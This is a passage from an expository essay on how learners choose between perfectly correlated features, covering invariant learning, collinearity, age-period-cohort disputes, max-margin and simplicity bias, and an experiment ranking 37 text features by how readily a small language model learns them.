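The first two rows follow from the match rates, and the rest are measurements by Lin and colleagues. Each method that lacked the environments performed much like one of the two single-feature rules, so it did well on one dataset and badly on the other. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) first trains an ordinary model, which is expected to rely on the shortcut. It then uses that model to sort the examples into artificial environments and looks for features that are stable across them. Colour is the better predictor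 in both training sets, so the ordinary model relies on it in both. EIIL therefore moves away from colour in both, which is correct in CMNIST, where colour is the shortcut, but wrong in MCOLOR, where colour is the cause. Someone who tested EIIL only on CMNIST could have wrongly concluded that it finds causal features.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, reach a similar result for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In their example, one part of the graph matches the label 80% of the time in every environment, while another part matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. When the environments are mixed, both parts match the label 80% of the time. Swapping which part is stable would leave the mixed data unchanged, so any method given only this data must fail in one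 of the two cases.

To exclude such ties, Chen and colleagues assume that in every environment one part is more strongly correlated with the label than the other, and they say this resolves the example from Lin and colleagues. As stated, the assumption doesn't seem to be enough, because both processes in that example satisfy it. The shortcut has the higher match rate throughout process A, and the cause does throughout process B. Someone still has to know whether the cause or the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label. Their method also uses an assistant model that has to be sensitive to changes in the environment, and choosing a suitable one can also draw on such knowledge.

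### A learner that knows what kind of shift to expect

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) show in *Nuisances via Negativa* that the problem remains even when only some things can change after training and the learner knows which. They consider families of distributions in which the link between the label and the shortcut can take any strength, while everything else stays fixed. The learner trains on one member of a family and must then do well on all of them.

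The proof uses two families of data distributions. In both, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a genuine feature matches it 90% of the time, and a shortcut matches it with a probability ρ that varies from 0 to 1 across the family. In family 1 the genuine feature comes first in the input and the shortcut second, and in family 2 the order is reversed. When ρ = 0.9, both features match the label equally often, so the two families produce identical data and it is impossible to tell from the training data which family it came from.

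With two yes/no inputs there are only 16 possible predictors, so Puli and colleagues check them all on family 1. The table gives the lowest accuracy within each family for some of these predictors. Exchanging the two features gives the figures for family 2.

| **Predictor** | **Family 1** | **Family 2** |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the first feature | 90% | 0% |
| Go by the second feature | 0% | 90% |
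| Answer +1 if either feature is +1 | 45% | 45% |
| Answer +1 only if both are +1 | 45% | 45% |
| Always answer +1 | 50% | 50% |

Predicting from the first feature is the only way to beat 50% on every member of family 1, but it fails completely on a member of family 2, so no predictor beats chance on every member of both families. The resulting theorem is that for any learning algorithm, there is a family in which some predictor is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, trained on one member, does no better than chance on another.

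### What perfect correlation adds

It still matters whether the correlation is perfect. In the example from Lin and colleagues, every combination of features occurs, so unlimited data determine the best guess for each kind of input in the training distribution. They don't determine which feature will keep its relationship with the label elsewhere. With the cows and camels, the data don't even determine how to label a cow on sand.

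Much also depends on whether the labels are reliable. If they are always right and the correlation is imperfect, a single cow on sand labeled "cow" eliminates the rule based on the ground. The construction in Lin and colleagues' theorem still works in that case, but only by treating the animal's shape as a perfect *effect* of the label. The shape might then stop matching the label somewhere else, though this is much less plausible than a cow standing on sand.

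Some remedies also fail when the correlation is perfect. A shortcut that always matches the label has the same relationship with it in every environment, and Chen and colleagues prove that even correct environment labels don't help then. Their assumption that one feature is more strongly correlated with the label than the other also fails, since both match it every time.

### The premises and what it takes to deny them

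The two-worlds proof shows only that any learner that succeeds in one world fails in the other. We need five premises to conclude that a learner can't be expected to choose the animal in our own world.

*The learner has only the training examples.* Rejecting this premise means giving the learner more data, and those data must differ between World 1 and World 2. A million more pictures of cows on grass would be the same in both worlds. Labelled conflict cases would differ, and so would Alavi's edited pictures. But keeping a picture's label after changing its background already assumes that the label doesn't depend on the background. In World 2 it does, so the edited pictures would be wrongly labelled.

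The argument assumes that the correlation is exact. If it isn't, a larger sample will eventually contain conflict cases, which distinguish the animal rule from the ground rule when the labels are reliable. If the labels are noisy, the results of Lin and colleagues and Puli and colleagues still apply, and filling the empty cells may not show which feature will continue to predict the label well under new conditions.

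*Both rules are in the hypothesis class*, the set of rules that a method can return. Cropping every picture to the animal's outline would exclude the ground rule, because the classifier would never receive the ground. This works in World 1 but scores 0% on conflict cases in World 2, as the proof requires. Whoever crops the pictures has to know which part to keep.

*The learner has no relevant preference.* Nobody thinks this is literally true of neural networks, but rejecting it helps only if the network's preference favours the causal feature. A preference for simple rules, for instance, helps only if the causal rule is the simpler one for that network. And if a preference raises accuracy on the conflict cases above 50% in World 1, it lowers accuracy below 50% by the same amount in World 2, so relying on it requires some reason to expect World 1.

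*Nobody tells the learner what the features mean.* The proof would still hold if the labels were 1 and 0 and the features were two anonymous columns of numbers. But if the label is the word "cow" and the learner already knows something about cows, the two worlds are no longer equally plausible. A person can also supply the meaning indirectly. Puli and colleagues know that an object's identity depends on its overall shape, so they destroy that shape by cutting each training picture into patches and shuffling them. If a model can still predict the label from the shuffled picture better than chance, it is probably using the shortcut. They then use this model to steer a second one away from the shortcut. On photographs of birds and on natural language inference, this closed more than 80% of the gap between ordinary training and methods that are given the shortcut's value for each example.

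A method may be unable to use even this knowledge. In one method that Puli and colleagues use, the second model weights each example by P(Y) / P(Y | shortcut), so examples count for more when the shortcut points to the wrong label. Under perfect correlation the shortcut always points to the right label, so P(Y | shortcut) is 1 for every example. With equal numbers of cows and camels, every picture then has a weight of ½, and the second model in effect trains on the original data.

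## Perfect versus nearly perfect correlation

Reweighting does nothing for the cow pictures because the ground matches the label every time. If it matched 99.9% of the time, reweighting could give more weight to the few pictures where it didn't. The difference between 99.9% and 100% is easiest to see in linear regression.

Suppose an outcome depends on two measurements:

y = *b*₁x₁ + *b*₂x₂

If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, this is the same as y = (*b*₁ + *b*₂)x₁. As with the weights on the animal and the ground, the data determine only the sum of the coefficients. If the sum is 2, then (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all fit perfectly. Statisticians call such predictors *collinear*.

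One common way to get a single answer is to take the *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest *b*₁² + *b*₂² and here is (1, 1). Gradient descent, the procedure behind most neural network training, also reaches this solution if both coefficients start at zero, even though it isn't set up to minimize the norm. It changes the coefficients in small steps that reduce the error, and because x₁ = x₂, every step changes both by the same amount. The difference between them therefore never changes, so if they start at (3, −3), they stop at (4, −2) instead.

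The even split depends on the units. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both lengths in centimetres, and we switch x₂ to millimetres. Every value of x₂ becomes ten times larger, so a perfect fit now requires *b*₁ + 10*b*₂ = 2. The minimum-norm solution is *b*₁ = 2/101 and *b*₂ = 20/101. An extra centimetre of x₁ now adds about 0.02 to the prediction, and an extra centimetre of x₂ adds about 1.98. The change of units therefore assigns 99% of the effect to x₂. Switching x₁ to millimetres instead would assign 99% to x₁.

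The same thing happens with the cows. With both features coded as ±1, the smallest weights were (½, ½). If someone codes the ground as ±10, the weights become 1/101 for the animal and 10/101 for the ground. A cow on sand then scores −0.98 and is classified as a camel. If the animal is coded as ±10 instead, the score is +0.98 and the cow is classified correctly. The minimum-norm solution gives more weight to whichever feature is coded with larger numbers.

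### The dispute over age, period and cohort

Social scientists have argued about a problem like this for decades. They want to divide a trend, such as a change in death rates, into the effects of age, of *period* (the year of observation, with its epidemics and medical advances) and of *cohort* (the year of birth). But age = period − cohort, so any two of these fix the third. Luo (2013), in *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach*, gives an artificial example with three age groups, three periods and five cohorts. All three of these solutions reproduce the same data exactly:

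| | **Change per age group** | **Change per period** | **Change per cohort** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | −2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Solution 2 | 0 | −1 | +2.5 |
| Solution 3 | +8 | −9 | +10.5 |

Under solution 1, the outcome falls as people get older, but under solution 3 it rises steeply.

The statistician Wenjiang Fu and the sociologists Yang Yang and Kenneth Land developed the *intrinsic estimator*, a minimum-norm solution to this problem. On Luo's data it returns solution 1. Yang, Schulhofer-Wohl and colleagues (2008) argue for it in *The Intrinsic Estimator for Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, using a real example and a simulation. The older approach was to choose an assumption, such as that the two youngest age groups have equal effects, and different assumptions can give very different results. The intrinsic estimator spares researchers that choice and always gives one answer. For a given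 way of setting up the regression, that answer varies less from sample to sample than any other constrained solution. In *Playing With the Rules and Making Misleading Statements*, Land (2016) recommends that researchers first try models with only one or two of the three factors, and use the estimator only if those models describe the data poorly.

Luo replies that the estimator makes an assumption that matters as much as the ones it replaced. The solutions that fit all lie on a line, and the estimator assumes that the true one is the point closest to zero. Where this point lies depends on how many age groups and periods the table has, and those numbers have nothing to do with mortality.

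The estimator also has the problem with units, because its results depend on how the effects are coded. A researcher can express each effect as a difference from the average or from one chosen group. In an ordinary regression this choice doesn't affect the conclusions. Luo, Hodges and colleagues (2016), in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, tried several codings on death rates of American women from 1960 to 1999. The estimated period effect rose sharply after 1975 when they coded effects as differences from the average, but stayed flat when they coded them as differences from the first group. They also prove that for any solution that fits the data, some coding makes the estimator return it. Te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues (2016), in *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends*, found that changing the coding made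 the estimator attribute a decline in American women's mortality to periods instead of cohorts, while every predicted death rate stayed the same.

Land answers that the intrinsic estimator uses differences from the average by definition, so the conflicting results come from some other estimator. This coding still requires leaving out one category of each factor and recovering its effect afterwards, but Land shows that the choice of category made almost no difference on American mortality data. I think Land has answered the charge of inconsistency but not the more serious one.

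Requiring everyone to measure in centimetres would also make the even split unique, but the real effects could still be uneven. In *Moore–Penrose Estimators of Age–Period–Cohort Effects*, Fosse and Winship (2018) say they know of no social, biological or cultural theory under which real effects should satisfy the estimator's constraint.

Simulations can hide this when the artificial data already satisfy the estimator's constraint. te Grotenhuis and colleagues describe a defence of the estimator that generated data from the estimator's own earlier results and then checked that it recovered them, a test any constrained method would pass. Yang and Land (2013), in *Misunderstandings, Mischaracterizations, and the Problematic Choice of a Specific Instance*, deny that they ever saw the method as a "magic bullet". Some users are less careful. *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses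 of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C*, which covers data up to 2021, presents its estimates as independent of arbitrary constraints.

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, propose finding bounds on the slopes instead of a single answer. The data determine any bends in the three trends, as well as two sums, age slope + period slope and period slope + cohort slope (−1 and 1.5 in Luo's example). An assumption about one slope therefore limits the other two.

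For prostate cancer in the United States, the two sums are 7.34 and 1.47 on the scale of their model. Fosse and Winship first assume that the risk never falls between the ages of 40 and 85. Given the bends in the data, the age slope must then be at least 8.10, so the period slope is at most −0.76 and the cohort slope at least 2.23. They then assume that the period effect did not fall continuously, since better screening should have raised the number of diagnoses at some point. This puts the age slope between about 8.1 and 11.8, the period slope between −4.5 and −0.8, and the cohort slope between 2.2 and 5.9. They stress that the data can't confirm either assumption, but both are claims about cancer that an oncologist could dispute.

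Bounds are less helpful for the cows. The data give *a* + *b* = 1, where *a* is the weight on the animal and *b* the weight on the ground. Assuming that neither weight is negative still allows every rule from the animal rule to the ground rule. Narrowing the range towards the animal requires an assumption that treats the two features differently, such as *a* > *b*. Bends don't help either. The bends in those trends can be separated because people of the same age appear in several periods, but the animal and the ground always match, so any function of one is the same function of the other.

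### How information returns as the correlation weakens

When two predictors have a correlation *r* just below 1, regression gives a unique answer, but an imprecise one. The *variance inflation factor*,

1/(1 − *r*²),

is the number of times larger the variance of each estimated coefficient is than it would be with uncorrelated predictors. It is also the number of times more data a researcher needs for the same precision.

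For the cows, this factor has a simple connection to conflict cases. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, as are grass and sand, and that the animal and the ground disagree in a share *q* of pictures. The correlation is then *r* = 1 − 2*q*, so 1 − *r*² = 4*q*(1 − *q*). A sample of *n* pictures has an expected *nq* conflict cases and is worth about 4*nq* pictures with uncorrelated features. For 10,000 pictures:

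| **Correlation** | **Share of conflict cases** | **Variance inflation** | **Expected conflict cases** | **Equivalent uncorrelated pictures** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 5.3 | 500 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 500 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 0% | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the information about which feature matters comes from cases where the two features disagree. At a correlation of 0.999, a researcher can make up for the shortage of these cases by collecting 500 times as much data, but at a correlation of 1, no amount of data is enough. Variance inflation from the correlation matters less when labels are reliable, because it multiplies the label noise.

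A network may not use the information in its training data, even when there is enough to tell the two features apart. In the counts of chest drains given earlier, the correlation between drain and pneumothorax is only about 0.11, which gives a variance inflation factor of 1.01. If the correlation was similar in the training images, a shortage of images showing one without the other can't explain why networks did worse on patients without drains.

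Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, measured how few exceptions to the correlation a network needs. Their simplest data are points in a plane that form four clusters, one for each combination of two binary features. They mixed examples in which one feature influences the other with examples in which they had set the features independently. When a straight line could separate the clusters, ordinary training remained accurate until about 99% of the examples were of the first kind. When they put the two kinds in separate training batches, it was enough for 1% of the examples to be independent.

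They then made the causal feature harder to learn than the shortcut. Networks now relied more on the shortcut, though less so as the share of independent examples grew, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. When the clusters overlapped, so that the causal feature could no longer predict every label, larger networks were instead more prone to use the shortcut, especially when independent examples were scarce.

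### Asking a trained model which feature it uses

Collinearity also affects attempts to find the important feature by inspecting a trained model. *Attribution* methods score how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can have all three of these properties:

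- faithful: it matches how the model in question uses the features
- stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model
- complete: it puts every pair of features in order

Suppose one training run produces a network that relies more on the animal, and another produces an equally good network that relies more on the ground. A faithful ranking puts the animal first for one network and the ground first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked.

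Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. To remedy this, they average the scores over many trained models, which gives interchangeable features equal scores. In the cow example, equal scores would correctly show that the data favour neither feature, but they would not help anyone select the animal over the other feature.

They also calculate how many experimental observations it takes to find out which of two correlated features has the larger effect. If the correlation is ρ, the number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², so ρ = 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many observations as uncorrelated features do. This figure applies only to experiments that change one feature but leave the correlation in place, as if adding a cow to a beach also meant adding grass. Caraker and colleagues point out that the required number doesn't depend on ρ if the experiment breaks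 the correlation.

The calculation also leaves out the recorded values of the other feature. Suppose one feature has effect β + δ and the other β − δ, and we want to know which is which. The outcome changes with the altered feature at a rate of either β + δ + ρ(β − δ) or β − δ + ρ(β + δ). These rates differ by 2δ(1 − ρ), and the required sample grows with the inverse square of that difference. But if a researcher records both features and puts them into a regression, the variance grows only as 1/(1 − ρ), by another formula in the same work. At ρ = 0.99, that is a factor of 100. So 1/(1 − ρ)² is not a lower limit for every method. Both expressions become infinite at ρ = 1, so neither method can tell perfectly correlated features apart unless the experiment breaks the correlation.

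### Methods that amplify the exceptions

Several well-known methods avoid shortcuts by giving conflict cases more influence. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, then trains a second network in which the examples the first got wrong count many times over. The first network is expected to learn the shortcut, so its mistakes should be mostly conflict cases. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pictures are conflict cases and the first network gets exactly those wrong. If each then counts 100 times, they make up a third of the training data instead of 0.5%, and the correlation between animal and ground falls from 0.99 to about 0.33.

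*Learning from Failure* trains two networks side by side. It pushes one of them towards whatever is easy to learn, and weights each example for the other network by

(loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the main network),

where the *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. If a cow on sand has a loss of 3 in the biased network and 1 in the main one, its weight is 0.75. A cow on grass with losses of 0.1 and 1 has a weight of 0.09.

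*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) requires the shortcut's value for each training example. It sorts the examples into groups, which here are the four cells of the table, and minimizes the average loss of the worst-performing group. The ground rule fails on cows on sand, so Group DRO penalizes it even if the training set contains only a few of them.

When the correlation is exactly 1, these methods have no exceptions to amplify. In Just Train Twice, a first network that learned the ground rule makes no mistakes, or makes them only on pictures that are hard for another reason, such as a blurry cow on grass. Counting the blurry cow 100 times doesn't help, because the animal and ground rules agree on it. The weights in Learning from Failure have the same limitation. In Group DRO, two of the four groups are empty and have no average loss, and both rules are perfect on the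 other two.

Even when the data contain exceptions to the correlation, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure assume that the network which learns first, or most easily, relies on the shortcut. Lin and colleagues point out that this may not hold. On their coloured digits, Learning from Failure did well or badly depending on which feature was the cause. They also note that Just Train Twice chooses its settings using a small validation set with annotated groups, which is another way the method can use knowledge of the shortcut.

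### Environments and invariant risk minimization

*Invariant risk minimization* relies on environment labels instead. It looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. Lin and colleagues turn this into a penalty by comparing the shared classifier's loss in each environment with the loss of a classifier fitted to that environment alone. If the shared classifier does worse, the representation includes something whose relationship to the label varies between environments.

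In the coloured digits from their first process, the shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses shape should be 75% confident in both, so its penalty is zero. A classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% in the other, but a shared classifier has to use a single confidence of about 85%. With the usual logarithmic loss, this compromise gives an average penalty of about 0.01. Colour is still the better predictor overall, with a loss of 0.42 against 0.56 for shape, so the penalty needs a weight of at least 14 before the method selects shape over colour.

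Now suppose that C = S on every input in every environment. Then for each environment *e* and each value *v*,

P*ₑ*(Y | S = *v*) = P*ₑ*(Y | C = *v*).

If the right-hand side is the same in every environment, so is the left-hand side, which makes the shortcut exactly as invariant as the cause. A classifier that uses S makes the same predictions on every training input as the same classifier applied to C, so both have the same loss and the same penalty, whatever the penalty's weight. This holds even when the environments differ in their share of cows, their cameras or their weather.

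Dividing the data differently doesn't help either. For data without environment labels, Lin and colleagues propose using side information, such as the time or place of each example, to find the division that makes the penalty largest. But if C and S agree on every picture, they agree in every subset, so no division makes the shortcut less stable than the cause.

For the method to work, the strength of the relationship between the shortcut and the label has to vary across environments; conflict cases alone are not enough. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, there would be plenty of conflict cases, but colour would be as invariant as shape, and the method would choose colour because it predicts better.

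Environment labels matter less when every picture is labeled correctly, because any picture where the two features conflict then rules out classifying by the ground, even if the data from all environments is pooled. They help most when the class labels are noisy, as with the digits, because then no rule is perfect and the shortcut can predict better than the causal feature.

### The same limit in causal discovery

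Causal-discovery algorithms try to reconstruct a causal diagram from patterns of dependence in data. Many assume *faithfulness*, which means that the arrows in the diagram imply every independence between two variables, including any that holds only after taking other variables into account.

A perfect correlation violates this assumption. Suppose the animal (C) determines the label (Y) and, through the photographer's habits, the ground (S), so the diagram has arrows from C to Y and from C to S. The diagram correctly implies that the label is independent of the ground given the animal. But in these data the label is also independent of the animal given the ground, because knowing the ground is enough to identify the animal. The diagram does not imply this second independence.

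The PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link if the pair is independent given other variables. When animal and ground are perfectly correlated, it would remove the link between animal and label because they are independent given the ground, and the link between ground and label because they are independent given the animal, which would leave the label with no causes.

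A related task is to find a *Markov boundary*, a smallest set of variables that, once known, leaves the others with no further information about the label. Under faithfulness there is only one. The cow pictures have two, the animal alone and the ground alone, so an algorithm that returns a single boundary has to pick one arbitrarily. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov et al., 2013) presents methods that search for all of them. On the cow pictures, a complete search would list both features as equally good predictors, but it wouldn't determine which one the label depends on.

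## Which feature learners prefer, and whether a preference counts as knowledge

The cow pictures give no reason to classify by the animal rather than the ground, but the trained classifier will still give some answer for a cow on sand. The training procedure determines that answer, and we can calculate it if the classifier is simple enough.

### The widest margin

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each picture. The first is +*a* for a cow and −*a* for a camel, and the second is +*b* for grass and −*b* for sand. It multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Many pairs of weights get every training picture right. One way to choose among them is to maximize the *margin*, which is how far the score of the closest training picture lies on the correct side of zero, relative to the size of the weights. Here it is the same for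 every training picture:

(*aw*₁ + *bw*₂) / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

This equals the length of the arrow (*a*, *b*) times the cosine of its angle with the arrow (*w*₁, *w*₂). The cosine is largest when the two arrows point the same way, so the maximum-margin weights are proportional to (*a*, *b*).

A cow on sand is the input (*a*, −*b*). With weights (*a*, *b*) it scores *a*² − *b*², and a camel on grass scores *b*² − *a*². The classifier therefore gets both conflict cases right if *a* is larger than *b*, and both wrong if *b* is larger. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and the weights scaled to length 1:

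| **Weights** | **Margin in training** | **Score for a cow on sand** |
|---|---|---|
| Animal only: (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| Ground only: (0, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Maximum margin: (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | −1.34 |

The maximum-margin classifier uses both features, but it calls the cow on sand a camel.

Gradient descent tends towards this solution even though it isn't set up to maximize the margin. A common measure of error is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the score multiplied by the correct label. The loss shrinks as *m* grows but never reaches zero, so the weights never stop growing. Both kinds of training picture push the weights in the direction (*a*, *b*), so the weights always equal their starting values plus *g* × (*a*, *b*). Because *g* keeps increasing during training, the starting values matter less and less. With squared error, training stops at a perfect fit, so the starting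 values still affect the final weights.

The influence of the starting values fades slowly, though. Suppose the weights start at (5, 0), which is the animal rule. The cow on sand then scores 5 − 3*g*, so the classifier still gets it right if training stops before *g* reaches 5/3, and answers "camel" only after that. With a step size of 1, reaching 5/3 takes about 120,000 steps, and by then the loss on the training pictures is below two millionths.

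Alavi proves a version for any number of shortcuts. Each feature is weighted by the square of its size. The classifier is right about an animal if the animal's square, plus the squares of the shortcuts that agree with it, exceeds the sum of the squares of those that disagree. Suppose the animal has size 3, the ground 2.5 and the sky 2. A cow on sand under a pasture-blue sky scores 9 + 4 − 6.25, which is positive. Under a white desert sky it scores 9 − 4 − 6.25, which is negative, because the ground and sky together outweigh the animal even though it is the largest feature.

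In the two-feature example, adding a single labelled cow on sand changes the best weights to (1, 0), the animal rule, however large *b* is, because the margin now has to be wide for both (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, −*b*). This holds even if only one training picture in a million is like this, since the maximum margin depends on which inputs occur and not on how often. Gradient descent may need a very long time to reach those weights.

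### Simple features and available features

Networks don't receive the animal and the ground as two numbers, so researchers needed another way to predict which feature a network would use. From 2020 on, the usual answer was *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn simple rules even when more complex ones fit equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. One class had a 0 and a car, the other a 1 and a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularization, training on deliberately disturbed images and combining several networks all failed to change this.

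Also in 2020, Hermann and Lampinen studied pairs of features that predicted the label equally well. Trained networks favoured the feature that was easier to decode from the untrained network's internal activity.

A network that classifies by the digit may still represent the photograph, the harder feature, separately. The later paper *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* ranks the features inside networks trained on the same digit-and-photograph task and finds that the top-ranked ones respond to the photograph.

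"Simple" is also vague, and Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work with something measurable. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) records how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output that training corrects independently of one another. Under squared error, the share of the error left in each pattern after time *t* is

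e^(−ηλ*t*),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's *eigenvalue*. When a pattern with λ = 10 has 1% of its error left, a pattern with λ = 1 still has 63%.

Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network trained on data that form clusters, with large clusters for the usual combinations and small ones for the exceptions. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The imbalance also remains at the end of training. If the cluster centres lie at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another, the direction of a cluster with a share π of the data gets a final weight of

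π / (σ² + π),

where σ² is the variance within clusters. For shares of 47.5% and 2.5%, the weights are 0.83 and 0.20 when σ² = 0.1, but 0.998 and 0.96 when σ² = 0.001. Exceptions therefore lose most of their influence when examples of the same kind vary a lot, as photographs do.

Lim and colleagues also show that the preference can persist under training methods that limit the margin, so the maximum-margin argument can't fully explain it. In several image collections, the shortcuts predicted the label less well than the core features did but aligned more closely with the top eigenfunctions.

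Their theory concerns data in which the correlation has exceptions, typically 5% of examples. If we apply the same kernel to the two-number example, where the correlation is perfect, the data form only two clusters, centred at (*a*, *b*) and (−*a*, −*b*). The top eigenfunction is then the score in the direction (*a*, *b*), so the larger feature again determines the prediction in the conflict cases.

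The way a network is trained can also affect which feature it prefers. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that colour dominated early and the digit's shape later. Training on smaller batches of examples reduced the reliance on colour. Their theory reproduces this, assuming the network already contains separate parts for the two features. The effect of batch size may not carry over to perfect correlation, since in the two-number example every picture pushes the weights the same way and batch size makes no difference.

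A network sometimes uses an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies images whose category depends on texture. Fine detail predicted the category better, but the networks relied on a few broad, slowly varying patterns. Once a network starts to fit the labels with those patterns, little error remains to make it learn the detail.

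*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains when more data overcomes such a preference. It treats learning as compression, where the learner selects the rule that minimizes the total length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of its errors.

Suppose the ground rule takes 100 bits to describe and the animal rule takes 1,000. If 1% of pictures are conflict cases, correcting the ground rule's errors takes about 0.08 bits per picture, so the animal rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 11,000 pictures. With 5% conflict cases, this happens after about 3,100. With none, the ground rule needs no corrections and stays 900 bits shorter however many pictures there are.

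In tests on partly artificial data, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. More training data moved learners away from simple shortcuts, but it could also make complicated, unreliable cues worth learning. In those cases, a smaller training set gave a more robust classifier.

### A strength score for 37 features of text

In 2026, the Redwood Research team that trained a language model on Spanish code and English prose extended the same test to a set of 37 text features, each with two values. A passage could contain code or not, sound confident or hedged, or be accurate or contain a false claim. Some features were mechanical, such as all capitals or "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with digits.

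The 37 features form 666 pairs, and for 663 of these the team could construct all four combinations of the two features. They trained on each pair twice, for example once with Spanish code against English prose and once with Spanish prose against English code. This gave 1,326 comparisons, all with the two features perfectly correlated in training. One language model wrote the passages and another checked the two features separately. Both classes used the same list of topics, so topic could not distinguish them.

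The learner was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y. In another, they left the model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, averaged over the passage. They tested both on the two missing combinations and measured how strongly the answers followed one feature over the other, in *nats*. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

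A single strength score per feature predicted most of the results. Scores fitted with one pair left out correctly predicted which feature the learner would prefer in that pair for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. If learners preferred feature A to B and B to C, they almost always preferred A to C.

For probes, the reason is close to the maximum-margin calculation. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the changes in average activation that the two features produce. A strongly regularized probe points roughly along *d*₁ + *d*₂, and a conflict passage differs from the average passage by half of *d*₁ − *d*₂. Their dot product gives a score proportional to |*d*₁|² − |*d*₂|², which is *a*² − *b*² again, with the sizes measured inside the model. The activation differences described the probe scores well but the fine-tuning scores less well, and the team could not explain exactly why.

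Leetspeak and the choice of language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired lying with an emotional tone and accuracy with a flat tone. The classifier still classified passages by tone when the lies were extreme, as in a flat-toned test passage about the tides in which every sentence was false. On a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, but only harmfulness became much stronger.

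The scores don't fully predict which feature the model learns. It learned mood when happy passages were confident and sad ones hedged, but confidence when happy passages were hedged and sad ones confident. When two features had nearly equal strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage, and repeating a run sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

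The researchers also tried to make learners prefer the weaker feature. Naming it in the prompt usually helped with fine-tuning but barely affected probes. On the larger model, naming the feature worked even for lying. The preference for some of the strongest features weakened when the prompt named them, perhaps because it had little room to grow.

They then added counterexamples, passages from the two missing cells labeled according to the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training data. This fits the maximum-margin argument, in which a conflict case has the same effect however many ordinary examples the data contains.

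In a further test, the team filled one of the two missing cells completely and left the other empty. Suppose code is the intended feature and the training data contain Spanish code, English prose and now English code, which has the same label as Spanish code. The English code rules out the language rule, but as with the single labelled cow on sand, two candidates remain. The rule could be "code" or "code or Spanish", because Spanish prose, the fourth cell, can still have either label.

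Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and gave the right answer in the fourth cell in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved features such as lying. The two-number classifier would do better, because its maximum-margin solution is the animal rule for any sizes *a* and *b*, even with a constant term that lets it express "cow or grass". The margin calculation is therefore a poor guide to what a language model does with a third cell.

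A human designed the experiments, but AI tools did much of the coding, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up describes its rigour as slightly below that of a mid-programme progress report from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It gives about an 80% chance that the overall story is right and a better-than-even chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. The ranking has the best support. Probe rankings from four other models correlated with the original at 0.98 to 0.99, and fine-tuning rankings at 0.82 to 0.92. The results on counterexamples and the third cell come from a less polished appendix and deserve less confidence.

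### Preferences learned from other data

A ranking like this depends partly on what the model learned before training on the ambiguous examples. Alex Warstadt and colleagues examined this in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). They used sets of sentences on which two rules, one about grammar and one about the surface of the text, always agreed. For instance, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly the sentences that contained "the". They fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on these sets and tested them on sentences where the two rules disagreed.

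The versions had first learned from different amounts of ordinary text, ranging from a million words to about 30 billion. Models with little of this *pretraining* mostly followed the surface rule. The version with the most had the strongest preference for the grammatical rule and needed few or no disambiguating examples to adopt it reliably.

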